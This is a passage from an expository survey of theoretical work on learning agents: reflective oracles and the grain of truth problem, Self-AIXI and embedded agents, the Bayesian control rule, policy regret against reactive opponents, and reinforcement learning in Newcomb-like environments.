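A program cannot always find out what another program will do by running it. If Ann's program simulates Bob's, and Bob's simulates Ann's, neither finishes. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed solving this problem with a reflective oracle. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that gives a program answers it may be unable to compute.

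A query to a reflective oracle consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$. It asks whether $T$, given $x$, outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$. If the true probability is higher than $p$, the oracle must answer yes. If it is lower, the oracle must answer no. If it is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. The program $T$ may use the same oracle, so some of the queries concern programs whose output depends on the answers. (If $T$ sometimes runs forever without an output, the oracle may treat those cases as 0s or 1s, provided it does so consistently.)

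Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$.

- If $1-q$ is above one half, the oracle must always answer yes. Then $q=1$, and the program never outputs 1.
- If $1-q$ is below one half, the oracle must always answer no. Then $q=0$, and the program always outputs 1.

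Both cases lead to a contradiction, so $1-q=\tfrac12$. The oracle answers yes half the time, and the program outputs 1 half the time. If the program queries the oracle about 0.3 instead of one half, the same reasoning shows that the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and the oracle answers yes 70 per cent of the time. The man in Damascus settled at 0.45 for a similar reason, since any other probability would have given him a reason to change it.

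No ordinary program can replace the oracle. If one could, the contrary program could compute the probability $q$ instead of consulting the oracle, and output 0 if $q$ was above one half and 1 otherwise. The contrary program would then involve no chance, so the oracle would have to give a definite yes or no about its output, and its output would contradict either answer.

Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. They list all possible queries and search for answers in stages. At stage $k$, the search covers only the first $k$ queries, rounds the probabilities of the answers to multiples of $2^{-k}$, and runs each program for at most $k$ steps. These limits make it possible to check in finite time whether the answers found so far are consistent. If they are, the search extends them to the next stage, and if no extension works, it goes back and tries other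 answers. Each stage has only finitely many candidates, so each early answer changes only finitely often, although no one can tell which change was the last.

### Bayesian agents that contain each other

With a reflective oracle, an agent can find a best reply without leaving the class of programs that use the oracle. Suppose that it has to choose between actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with expected payoffs $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ between 0 and 1. Leike and colleagues construct a program that outputs 1 with probability

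$$\tfrac12\big(V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1\big)$$

and ask the oracle whether this is above one half. If $\alpha$ is worth 0.6 and $\beta$ 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the two actions are worth the same, the oracle may randomise, and either answer leads to a best action. The agent's Bayesian mixture also belongs to the class. An environment made up of a computable game and other agents of this kind is therefore one that the agent's prior already includes, which solves the grain of truth problem for this class.

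Wyeth and colleagues explain how the solution avoids the impossibility results. The solution does not meet Nachbar's condition on deterministic policies, because the class contains a policy that queries the oracle about a different program on the list in each round and takes the action that program is less likely to take. Every deterministic policy in the class therefore differs from it in some round. Foster and Young's argument does not apply either, because the class contains only countably many games, and a bonus drawn from a continuous range will usually produce a game outside it. Within the class, the oracle's treatment of programs that never finish also affects the players' beliefs. This effect is enough to make two actions exactly equal in value, so Ann and Bob can both randomise in matching pennies.

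Leike and colleagues also prove that in any computable environment with several agents, there are limit-computable policies that are best replies to each other, even after histories that never occur. This result applies to agents that already know each other's policies. For agents that have to learn, the outcome depends on whether they know which game they are playing.

Bayesian agents that do not know the game can fail even with a grain of truth. In an example from the same paper, Ann repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and Bob always shows heads. Ann wins two rounds in three. She would do better by always showing heads, and Bob would do better by avoiding her predictable moves. But suppose each is 99 per cent sure that any departure from their routine will lead to a payoff of 0 forever. Each then expects at most 0.01 a round from departing, whereas the routine gives Ann two thirds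 and Bob one third. Both therefore keep to their routines and never see evidence against the penalty they fear.

Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling, a method dating from 1933. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Ann would sooner or later draw an environment without the penalty, try something else, and find that nothing bad happened. If all agents use this method over the reflective class, the probability that each is playing within $\varepsilon$ of a best reply approaches 1 in any computable game, even if no one knows the game beforehand. The agents may still be badly wrong about what would happen after histories they never see. The method is also risky when the penalty is real. Catt and colleagues cite a result that agents with certain stronger guarantees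 of long-run optimality are certain to destroy themselves eventually.

For agents that do know the game, Leike and colleagues appealed to Kalai and Lehrer's theorem but did not fully prove that its conditions hold. Wyeth and colleagues prove this. Bayesian agents who share a reflective oracle and repeat a known computable game eventually play almost as they would in an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. They do not need to know that the others are Bayesian, although the earlier paper had supposed that they did. The agents can end up randomising even though no rule requires it. A Bayesian agent always has a deterministic best reply, but that policy may not belong to the class, and the best reply that does belong may randomise when actions are tied. The 2024 paper also extends the construction from two actions to any finite number.

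The main weakness is that every player must use the *same* oracle. Two friends choosing between a north and a south café can both consistently expect north or both consistently expect south. An oracle that answers queries about both of their programs has to settle on one of these patterns, so it does part of the coordinating that the friends would otherwise have to do for themselves. Wyeth and colleagues admit that it is hard to justify a shared oracle for separate players, though they speculate that members of a common culture might have something like it. They find the assumption more sensible for a single agent that uses one oracle to predict both its environment and itself. (Other researchers respond to a missing grain of truth by replacing the single prior with credal sets.)

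### An agent that predicts its own actions

Planning every later action, as AIXI does, takes an enormous amount of calculation. People usually plan less thoroughly and rely on some idea of how they tend to behave. Catt and colleagues build an idealised agent that does this, called Self-AIXI. It has a mixture $\xi$ of possible environments, like AIXI, and a second mixture $\zeta$ of policies that it might itself be following. At each step it chooses

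$$a_t=\arg\max_{a}\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{t-1},a),$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{t-1},a)$ is the expected payoff if it takes $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. It then adds the action to its record and updates $\zeta$. Because it always picks the best current action, its record looks slightly better than its forecast, so the next forecast improves.

Self-AIXI is a form of sophisticated choice in which the agent learns from experience to forecast its own future actions. It also assigns a probability to the act it is about to choose. Some decision theorists would forbid this, but Self-AIXI does not use that probability to compare its options.

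Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected payoff approaches AIXI's under two assumptions. The first is that the mixture $\zeta$ includes the policy Self-AIXI actually follows, which is the grain of truth condition applied to the agent itself. Adding that policy to the list changes $\zeta$ and therefore the policy Self-AIXI follows, which is the same loop as before. Wyeth and colleagues show that the class of policies that use a reflective oracle contains a suitable policy, so an agent can have consistent beliefs about its own conduct. The second assumption limits how far the agent's value may fall short of the best possible value after actions it does not normally take, and Catt and colleagues only conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies it.

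The coin example shows why such an assumption matters. The agent can take a sure 70 or toss a coin, where heads pays 100 and tails leads to a choice between 0 and 100. Suppose the agent faces this problem every day and counts only that day's payoff. If it estimates from its record that it has a 0.2 probability of taking the 100 after tails, it values tossing at 60 and takes the 70. It would in fact take the 100 after tails, but because it never tosses, it never collects the evidence that would correct its forecast.

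Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove the second assumption by making Self-AIXI choose at random some of the time. If it does so at one choice in twenty, it will sometimes toss the coin by chance, and when the coin lands tails it will take the 100 in 97.5 per cent of cases. Once its forecast reflects this, tossing is worth 98.75, and it tosses on most days. Because it never stops choosing at random, it averages about 98 instead of 100. Still assuming the grain of truth, Kim and Lee prove that the agent comes within some $\varepsilon$ of the best payoff, where $\varepsilon$ depends on how often it chooses at random.

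Their own agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment. It predicts the total payoff that will follow each available action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. These payoffs depend on what it will do later, so it too needs a prior that includes the consequences of its own policy. If AIQI learns from a record of somebody else's behaviour, it may choose actions that would be best only if that person made all the later choices. In the coin example, it would not toss the coin after learning from someone who always took the 0.

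Catt and colleagues also tested computable approximations of the two agents. The Self-AIXI approximation outperformed the AIXI one in three small environments and matched it in two others. This suggests that an agent can save planning effort by learning from its own behaviour, although neither program has the guarantees of the ideal agents.

One detail in the definition of Self-AIXI reopens an old dispute. Wyeth and colleagues notice that a formula in the original paper does not update the self-model on the action under consideration, which they think was unintended. To see why the difference can matter, suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely to be someone who always goes to the gym or someone who never does. Going today has a value of −1 to her because of the effort, and going regularly from tomorrow has a value of 4, whatever she does today.

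| | Forecast updated on today's choice | Forecast left as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Go today | $-1+4=3$ | $-1+2=1$ |
| Stay at home | $0$ | $2$ |

She should go if she treats today's visit as evidence about her later visits, and stay at home if she does not. Wyeth and colleagues describe the first kind of agent as an evidential decision theorist and the second as a one-step causal decision theorist.

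### Why choosing is not observing

An agent may learn something about its own habits from its actions. As Ortega and Braun argued in 2010, it is much more dangerous for the agent to treat its choices as evidence about the rest of the world.

An agent faces a machine with two levers and has two hypotheses, which it thinks equally likely. Under one the left lever is better, and under the other the right lever is. The agent picks a hypothesis at random and pulls the lever that is better under it. Suppose it pulls the left lever.

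If the agent now conditions on "left" as though it had observed the pull, it reasons that the first hypothesis would have led to this action for certain and the second never would. So

$$P(\text{left is better}\mid\text{left})=\frac{\tfrac12\cdot 1}{\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 0}=1.$$

The agent has become certain without learning anything about the machine. Its calculation would be right if someone who knew which lever was better had chosen the lever, but the agent chose it effectively at random.

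The remedy is to treat the action as an intervention, meaning something that the agent sets from outside the model. An intervention can affect what happens next, but it is not evidence about what was already the case. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) gives the resulting probability of a hypothesis $m$ after $t$ steps as

$$P(m\mid\hat h_t)=\frac{P(m)\prod_{\tau=1}^{t}P(o_\tau\mid m,h_{\tau-1},a_\tau)}{\sum_{m'}P(m')\prod_{\tau=1}^{t}P(o_\tau\mid m',h_{\tau-1},a_\tau)}.$$

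The hat marks a history in which the actions are interventions. The formula contains the probability of every observation given the action before it, but no probability for the actions themselves. Suppose the left lever pays out with probability 0.8 if it is the better one and 0.3 if it is not. The probability that left is better then develops as follows:

| | Action treated as an observation | Action treated as an intervention |
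|---|---|---|
| Before pulling | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After pulling the left lever | 1 | 0.5 |
| After pulling it and winning | 1 | 0.73 |
| After pulling it and losing | 1 | 0.22 |

In the middle column, the agent's beliefs cannot change, even after a long run of losses. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) concedes that nearly all methods of adaptive control work well without mentioning causality. Most can ignore it because they predict only observations. AIXI, for example, updates its weights using what the environment returns after each action. The mistake becomes possible when one model predicts both the observations and the agent's own actions. *Convergence of Bayesian Control Rule* (2010) states that an agent should aim to predict effects given causes.

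Under Ortega and Braun's Bayesian control rule, the agent draws a hypothesis at each step according to its current probability and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. The rule does not always maximise expected payoff, and an agent using it can learn far more slowly than one that does. If the agent can find out which of the machine's levers is better only by pulling the same lever ten times in a row, an agent that draws afresh each time has only a 1 in 512 chance of doing so in its next ten pulls. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* suggests keeping to one hypothesis for several steps, much as the Thompson sampling agents of Leike and colleagues do.

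### Agents that include themselves in the world

An agent's choice can be good evidence about the world if something in the world chooses in the same way. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* had already mentioned the possibility of giving AIXI probabilities for its own actions and conditioning on them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds a whole framework on this idea. Its agents consider complete "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and everything it observes. If $u$ is a universe, its weight after a history is proportional to

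$$w(u)\,\prod_{\tau=1}^{t}u(a_\tau\mid h_{\tau-1})\;u(o_\tau,r_\tau\mid h_{\tau-1},a_\tau).$$

Ortega and Braun leave out the factors $u(a_\tau\mid h_{\tau-1})$. Self-AIXI also learns from its actions, but it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. An embedded agent can learn about other agents by watching itself.

Suppose that such an agent faces the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, where both players get 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. It gives probability $c$ to universes in which the other player runs the same program and will make the same choice. In the remaining universes, the other player cooperates half the time regardless. If its own choice is equally likely in both kinds of universe, then

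$$U(\text{cooperate})=2c+(1-c)=1+c,\qquad U(\text{defect})=c+2(1-c)=2-c.$$

It should cooperate if $c$ is above one half. An agent that treats its own choice as an intervention would defect for any value of $c$, because it holds the other player's behaviour fixed.

For two copies of one program, the evidential calculation gives the right forecast, because both will do the same thing. This is consistent with the lever example, where the agent mistook its own random choice for that of someone who knew more, whereas a copy's choice does have the same origin as the agent's. A universe that described the lever agent correctly would give "left" the same probability whichever lever was better, so the factors for the action would cancel. An embedded agent therefore needs an accurate model of how it makes its choices. A causal decision theorist can accept the forecast and still raise the same objection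 as in Newcomb's problem.

The framework also gives a reason to expect some similarity from the start. Like AIXI, its universal agent favours universes with short descriptions, and a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs of the same length. The paper proves that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, though the amount may be too small to affect a choice. In the example above, the agent cooperates only if it gives copies more than half of the total weight.

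If embedded agents have a grain of truth, they come to play what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, up to a small error $\varepsilon$. Each agent's policy is then a best reply given its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices are connected with those of others. These beliefs can be wrong about actions the agent never takes. Suppose two copies have always defected, and each gives probability $c$ to facing a copy and $1-c$ to facing someone who always defects. Both hypotheses predict the same history, so the history does not change $c$. Cooperating is worth $2c$ and defecting is worth 1. If $c$ is below one half, both agents keep defecting and never find out that cooperation would have worked. Agents need to meet further conditions to reach an equilibrium that reflects their actual similarity.

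To secure the grain of truth, the paper replaces the reflective oracle with a reflective universal inductor, a model that can predict universes in which agents use the same model to make their own predictions. The paper proves that this inductor exists. However, the universal agent also relies on a prior over all computable universes, and no program can calculate exact predictions from that prior, so the guarantees apply to idealised agents. Systems that jointly predict text or sensor data and their own actions resemble these agents in form, but a finite model trained on limited data may give no weight to the universe it is in.

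## Repeated play against an opponent that reacts, 1997 to 2024

An agent can also use one of the low-regret learning rules that go back to Hannan, which need no prior. But regret is calculated as if the opponent would have made the same moves whatever the agent did, so an agent with low regret can still do badly if the opponent reacts to it. Since the late 1990s, researchers have looked for standards that take such reactions into account, and for opponents against which an agent can meet those standards.

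### Learning the payoffs without a prior

*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Decision Making* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 1997) studies an agent that plays against nature without knowing the table of payoffs. In one example, the newly married Bob makes either tea or coffee every evening before his wife comes home. Which drink she would like depends on her mood. He can't predict her mood, and at first he doesn't know how she reacts to either drink in any mood. He has no probabilities for her moods or her reactions. Under imperfect monitoring, he learns afterwards only how much she liked the drink, while under perfect monitoring he also learns what mood she was in.

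Monderer and Tennenholtz judge an action by its competitive ratio, which is the best payoff available in a state divided by the action's own payoff in that state. The agent wants the action whose highest ratio is lowest. In the farmer's table, sorghum's highest ratio is 60/20 = 3, in a wet year, and rice's is 100/40 = 2.5, in a dry year. A farmer who plants rice therefore always gets at least 40 per cent of the better crop's payoff.

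Under perfect monitoring, an agent can learn to meet this standard. It records every payoff it sees and assigns each action a ratio of 1 in any state where that action is untried. It usually takes the action whose highest ratio so far is lowest, and occasionally takes one at random. For any small $\delta$, there is a number of rounds after which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the fraction of rounds in which the agent has missed the standard stays at or below $\delta$. That number grows only polynomially with $1/\delta$ and the size of the table. This holds even if nature knows the payoffs and responds to the whole history.

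The occasional random action is essential. Suppose action A pays 1 in state 1 and action B pays 2 in state 2. Nature can predict a deterministic agent, so it chooses state 1 whenever the agent is about to take A and state 2 whenever the agent is about to take B. The agent never sees what A pays in state 2 or what B pays in state 1, so it can't tell whether these payoffs are 10 and 30, in which case it should take B, or 30 and 10, in which case it should take A.

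Under imperfect monitoring, randomising does not help either. Take two possible tables that differ only in the payoffs of B:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, in both tables | 200 | 40 | 8 |
| B, in one table | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| B, in the other table | 20 | 4 | 100 |

Suppose nature draws the three states with equal probability. A pays 200, 40 and 8 in both tables, while B pays 100, 20 and 4 in the first and 20, 4 and 100 in the second. An agent that sees only its own payoffs cannot tell the tables apart, because each action pays the same amounts equally often in both. In the first table the agent should take A, which pays twice as much as B in every state. In the second it should take B, whose highest ratio is 10, compared with 12.5 for A. An agent that cared about its average payoff could take A without knowing which table is true, because A has the higher average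 in both. To choose by competitive ratio, the agent also has to know what the other action would have paid in the *same* state.

The maximin rule does not require this. An agent can try every action once and from then on take the one whose lowest payoff so far is highest. With $n$ actions, at most $n-1$ rounds give it less than the highest payoff that any single action guarantees, even if it sees only its own payoffs and never randomises. A farmer who follows this rule may plant sorghum for years, but she switches to rice after the first wet year in which sorghum pays her 20, and from then on she always gets at least 40.

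All of these results hold even if nature reacts to the agent, because Monderer and Tennenholtz judge each round by the state that actually occurred. They do not ask whether other actions would have led to better states.

### No regret against tit-for-tat

Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move. The agent's payoffs are:

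| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

An agent that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 104. An agent that always cooperates gets 300. Their regrets are:

| | Total payoff | Best fixed action against the same moves | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | Defect, 104 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | Defect, 500 | 200 |

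By this measure the defector could not have done better, although it earns about 1 per round and the cooperator earns 3. Defection also has a perfect competitive ratio of 1, because it is the better action against either of the opponent's moves.

Every rule with low regret has this problem. With the opponent's move held fixed, the agent gains 2 more by defecting than by cooperating if the opponent cooperates, and 1 more if the opponent defects. Each time the agent cooperates, it adds at least 1 to its regret for not having always defected. If its average regret falls below 0.01, it must be defecting in at least 99 per cent of rounds, no matter how willing the opponent was to cooperate. As de Farias and Megiddo observe in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* (2003), such an agent would have done better by cooperating if its opponent was playing tit-for-tat.

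### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that when the opponent reacts, regret compares the agent's result with an impossible situation, in which the agent plays another action but the opponent still responds to its original moves. An agent can even lower its regret by making the alternatives worse. If an action provokes the opponent into a move against which every action gives no reward, the agent can repeat that action forever without adding to its regret.

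Let $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the payoff in round $t$ when the agent's actions up to then are $a_1,\dots,a_t$. This notation allows the opponent to respond to earlier actions in any way. Stated in payoffs, the agent's policy regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a,\dots,a)\;-\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\Big].$$

Ordinary regret has $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a)$ in the first sum, so it replaces only the current action. Ordinary regret and policy regret are equal if the opponent does not react. Against tit-for-tat, the defector's policy regret is $300-104=196$ and the cooperator's is 0. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether an agent with low policy regret must also have low ordinary regret. The cooperator shows that it need not, since its ordinary regret is 200.

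Policy regret is still a limited standard, because it compares the agent only with agents that repeat one action. An agent that cooperates for 99 rounds and then defects gets 302, more than it would have earned by repeating any single action.

Arora and colleagues prove that no agent can guarantee a policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Suppose an agent has two actions and begins with one of them with probability $p\ge\tfrac12$. An opponent who remembers this first move can make every later payoff 0 if the agent began with that action and 1 if it began with the other. The agent then loses an average of $p$ per round compared with always taking the other action. Its ordinary regret is zero, because its actions make no difference from the second round on. The agent cannot learn to avoid the loss, because it makes its first move before it has seen anything.

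A more forgiving opponent can still defeat a particular rule. Exp3 is a widely used learning rule that takes each action with a probability that depends on past results. An opponent can repeat Exp3's calculations and set the loss for each action equal to that action's current probability. With two actions, the probabilities drift towards one half, so the agent loses about one half per round. If the agent always took the same action instead, the opponent's copy of Exp3 would assign that action a low probability, and the agent's losses would become small.

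### Holding an action for a block of rounds

An agent can do better if the opponent has bounded memory, meaning that the payoff depends only on the agent's current action and its previous $m$ actions. For tit-for-tat, $m$ is 1. Arora and colleagues adapt any ordinary learning rule to such an opponent by dividing the game into blocks of $\tau$ rounds. The rule picks an action at the start of each block, the agent repeats it until the block ends, and the rule then receives the average payoff as if the block had been a single round.

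With blocks of ten rounds against tit-for-tat, the agent's total payoff in a block depends on what it did in that block and the one before:

| | Cooperate for ten rounds | Defect for ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| After a block of cooperation | 30 | 14 |
| After a block of defection | 27 | 10 |

Cooperation now has the higher payoff in both rows, so a rule with low regret over blocks learns to cooperate for the same reason it previously learned to defect. Blocks of three rounds are long enough in this game.

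If the original rule has a regret of at most $R(J)$ after $J$ rounds, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the policy regret of the version with blocks is at most

$$\tau\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

The first term is the rule's own regret over $T/\tau$ blocks, each of which counts for $\tau$ rounds. The middle term arises because the opponent may still be reacting to the previous block's action during the first $m$ rounds of a block, which adds at most $m$ to the regret per block. The last term covers an incomplete block at the end. Longer blocks make the middle term smaller but leave the rule with fewer results to learn from. When $R(J)$ grows like $\sqrt J$, the best block length grows like $T^{1/3}$ and the policy regret like $T^{2/3}$.

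For Exp3 with two actions and $m=1$, the bound is about $4.3\,T^{2/3}$, apart from smaller terms. Over a million rounds of the prisoner's dilemma above, the agent would use blocks of about 47 rounds and earn at most about 0.2 a round less than it would by always cooperating. Over a thousand rounds, the bound is about 2.1 a round, which is more than the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so it gives no useful guarantee. The agent does not need to know $m$, but the proof requires blocks longer than $m$. If the agent knows $m$, it can ignore the first $m$ rounds of every block when evaluating the action.

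Arora and colleagues left open whether another method could improve on $T^{2/3}$. In 2014, Ofer Dekel and others showed that, in general, no method can do so when the agent sees only its own payoffs. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) cite this result in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*.

### Environments that allow recovery

De Farias and Megiddo had already used blocks in 2003, in an algorithm that chooses among whole strategies, which they call experts, such as constant defection or tit-for-tat. Each time the agent returns to an expert, it follows that expert for one round longer than the time before. At the start of its $i$-th block, it picks an expert at random with probability $1/i$ and otherwise picks the one with the highest average payoff. It computes each average only from what it earned while following that expert and does not estimate what the others would have earned.

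Against any opponent, the agent's long-run average payoff is at least as high as the average it earned while following any one expert. But an expert may have done badly only because the agent had previously followed a different one. De Farias and Megiddo use a game of matching pennies to show that an agent cannot always avoid this. The opponent has a secret sequence of 20 heads and tails, and plays at random for the first 20 rounds. If the agent's choices in those rounds matched the sequence, the opponent lets it win every later round. Otherwise he keeps playing at random. One of the experts may recommend the right sequence, but an agent that has to work out which expert to trust has only one attempt, and if it guesses at random, its chance of matching the sequence is about one in a million.

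They therefore assume that the opponent is flexible, meaning that the average payoff from following an expert approaches the same limit whatever happened before. Against a flexible opponent, the agent eventually does as well as if it had followed the best expert from the start. Tit-for-tat is flexible towards constant cooperation, because it cooperates again after the agent has cooperated for one round. An opponent that gives less and less weight to older moves can also be flexible, even though it never completely forgets them.

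In *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (2004), de Farias and Megiddo call an environment reactive if it responds to the agent's actions. An airline's prices, for example, affect what its competitors charge, whereas a commuter's choice of route has almost no effect on traffic. The paper replaces flexibility with a definition of an expert's value that applies to any opponent. The value is roughly the highest long-run average that the agent can be sure of if it starts following the expert at any point, whatever has happened before. Against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation has a value of 3. Against an opponent who defects forever after a single defection, constant cooperation has a value of 0, because the agent may already have defected. Constant defection has a value of 1, so the algorithm guarantees only 1, although an agent that had cooperated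 from the beginning would have earned 3.

The 2004 paper also compares ways of experimenting. With the original probability of $1/i$, the number of blocks the paper's bounds require grows exponentially with the desired accuracy. If the probability falls more slowly, for example as $1/\sqrt i$, the growth is only polynomial. An agent that does all its experimenting at the start learns quickly but cannot notice if the opponent later changes. One that experiments at a constant rate can notice, but the experiments keep reducing its reward.

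The block method of Arora and colleagues gives a definite rate and allows the opponent to change the payoffs arbitrarily from round to round, as long as his memory is short. De Farias and Megiddo allow longer memories and more complex strategies, but their results are useful only if the opponent gives the agent a chance to recover. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) also attributes the difficulty of such problems to traps, which are mistakes the agent cannot recover from. The paper proves that, for any countable class of environments that satisfy a condition called value-stability, a single policy can achieve the best possible long-run average payoff in all of them.

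### Opponents that respond to a policy

Nguyen-Tang and Arora study opponents who respond to the agent's current policy as well as to its earlier ones. In one of their examples, a government sets tax rates and citizens then decide whether to move away. They use Markov games, in which play passes through a series of states that depend on both players' actions. Each episode lasts $H$ steps and starts from the same state, and the agent chooses a policy for the whole episode. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the agent has $A^{HS}$ deterministic policies. Two actions, ten states and five steps give $2^{50}$, or about a million billion.

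The agent could treat each policy as a separate action and try them all. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that in the worst case it can do no better, even if the opponent always responds by the same rule and forgets all earlier policies. The opponent may respond to two almost identical policies in completely different ways, so the agent learns nothing about a policy until it tries it. Seeing the opponent's full strategy after every episode does not help, because the agent still does not know how the opponent would have responded to a different policy.

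Nguyen-Tang and Arora make learning possible by assuming that the opponent is consistent. If two of the agent's policies prescribe the same behaviour in a state at a given step, a consistent opponent responds to both the same way there. In the example, the agent then has only $5\cdot10\cdot2=100$ responses to learn. They give an algorithm whose policy regret grows like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes. This is slower than $T^{2/3}$, but these opponents must follow one rule, whereas those of Arora and colleagues may change theirs at any time. If the opponent also remembers earlier policies, a different algorithm achieves the same growth by keeping each policy for many episodes. Its bound gets worse if some situations arise only rarely.

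Nguyen-Tang and Arora consider consistency natural for an opponent who pursues his own interests, because arbitrary responses would not benefit him. But an opponent who looks ahead will often violate it. The employer who decides whether to hand over the keys to the shop responds to what the employee would do in a *later* state, once he has them. The employer can therefore respond differently to two employees, one honest and one not, who behave identically until then. The condition thus excludes many of the cases where others' ability to predict the agent matters most. Nguyen-Tang and Arora also leave computing time aside, and their algorithms would have to search all $2^{50}$ policies in the example.

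### Learning in Newcomb-like environments

In a standard Markov decision process, the next state and the payoff depend on the current state and the agent's action. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) defines a Newcomb-like decision process, in which both also depend on the policy $\pi$, so the payoff becomes $R(s,a,s',\pi)$. The environment can respond to $\pi$ in any way, including ways that would not be rational for a player in a game.

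Self-driving cars illustrate the difference. Suppose a company tests a car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same every day, and careful driving gets better results. The company then sells many cars that always drive carefully. Once other drivers know this, they cut the cars off and don't yield to them. The test results don't cover this situation, because during the test other drivers didn't know when the car would drive carefully.

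Bell and colleagues ask what happens to an agent that learns the values of actions in the usual way. In a problem with one state, such an agent keeps an estimate $Q(a)$ for every action. After taking an action and receiving payoff $r$, it moves the estimate towards $r$:

$$Q(a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(a)+\alpha\,r.$$

An $\varepsilon$-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate $Q(a)$ except for a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. A softmax agent takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the temperature. As the temperature falls towards zero, the softmax agent also concentrates on the actions with the highest estimates.

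In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not how it will randomise. If the agent takes one box with probability $x$, the average payoffs are

$$Q(\text{one box})=10x,\qquad Q(\text{both boxes})=5+10x.$$

Whatever $x$ is, the agent finds that taking both boxes pays 5 more, so it learns to take both. Yet its average payoff is $5+5x$, which is highest when it always takes one box. It therefore earns 5 a round instead of 10, much as the low-regret agent ends up defecting against tit-for-tat.

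The outcome depends on what the predictor can foresee. If the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, including the result of any randomising, an ordinary decision process can describe the problem. The agent's payoffs are higher after taking one box, so it learns to do that.

The main theorem of Bell and colleagues covers agents that keep trying every action, whose estimates of each action's value become accurate, and that increasingly take the actions with the highest estimates. If such an agent's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, under which every action the agent takes is at least as good as every alternative when the policy is held fixed. If an alternative were better, the agent's estimates would eventually show this and the agent would change its policy. An agent that stops experimenting can settle on a policy that isn't ratifiable. In Newcomb's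 problem, for example, it can keep taking one box because it never finds out that taking both would pay more.

Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever payoffs and transitions change continuously with the policy. There may be several, some better than others. Suppose an agent has to meet a partner who uses the same policy, and the payoff is 2 if they meet at one place and 1 if they meet at the other. Always going to the worse place is ratifiable, so the agent can get stuck there.

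### When learning does not settle

In a version of Death in Damascus without travel costs, surviving is worth 10 and dying 0, and Death knows only the probability that the man will go to each city. The man's best policy is to toss a fair coin, which gives him 5 on average. This is the only ratifiable policy, but an $\varepsilon$-greedy agent cannot converge to it, because at any time it strongly favours one city. As it explores less often, its average payoff falls towards 0.

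A softmax agent can learn a mixed policy. Bell and colleagues tested one on a variant in which a man who meets Death in Aleppo still gets 5. If he goes there with probability $a$, going is worth $10-5a$ and staying is worth $10a$. These values are equal at $a=2/3$, which is both the only ratifiable policy and the best one. His average payoff is $20a-15a^2$, five times that of the absent-minded driver who continues with probability $a$. They ran at least 20,000 trials of 5,000 rounds at each of many cooling speeds, and the agent reliably reached the best policy if its temperature fell slowly enough.

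Slow cooling does not always help. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy chooses each action a third of the time. When a softmax agent comes close to this policy, what it learns moves it away again. Bell and colleagues prove that if the agent cools slowly, its policy almost surely never settles.

Bell and colleagues' other example is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent uses the same probabilities as the agent. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. If the agent mostly plays rock, so does the opponent, and paper looks best. Once the agent switches to paper, scissors looks best, and then rock again. In five simulated runs, an $\varepsilon$-greedy agent went round this cycle more and more slowly. Bell and colleagues believe that neither kind of agent converges in this game, and that for the $\varepsilon$-greedy agent even the long-run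 share of each action never settles, but they have not proved it. Convergence would not help the agent, because the only ratifiable policy plays each option equally often and loses 3 a round on average, the worst result any policy can give. An agent that always played rock would draw every round.

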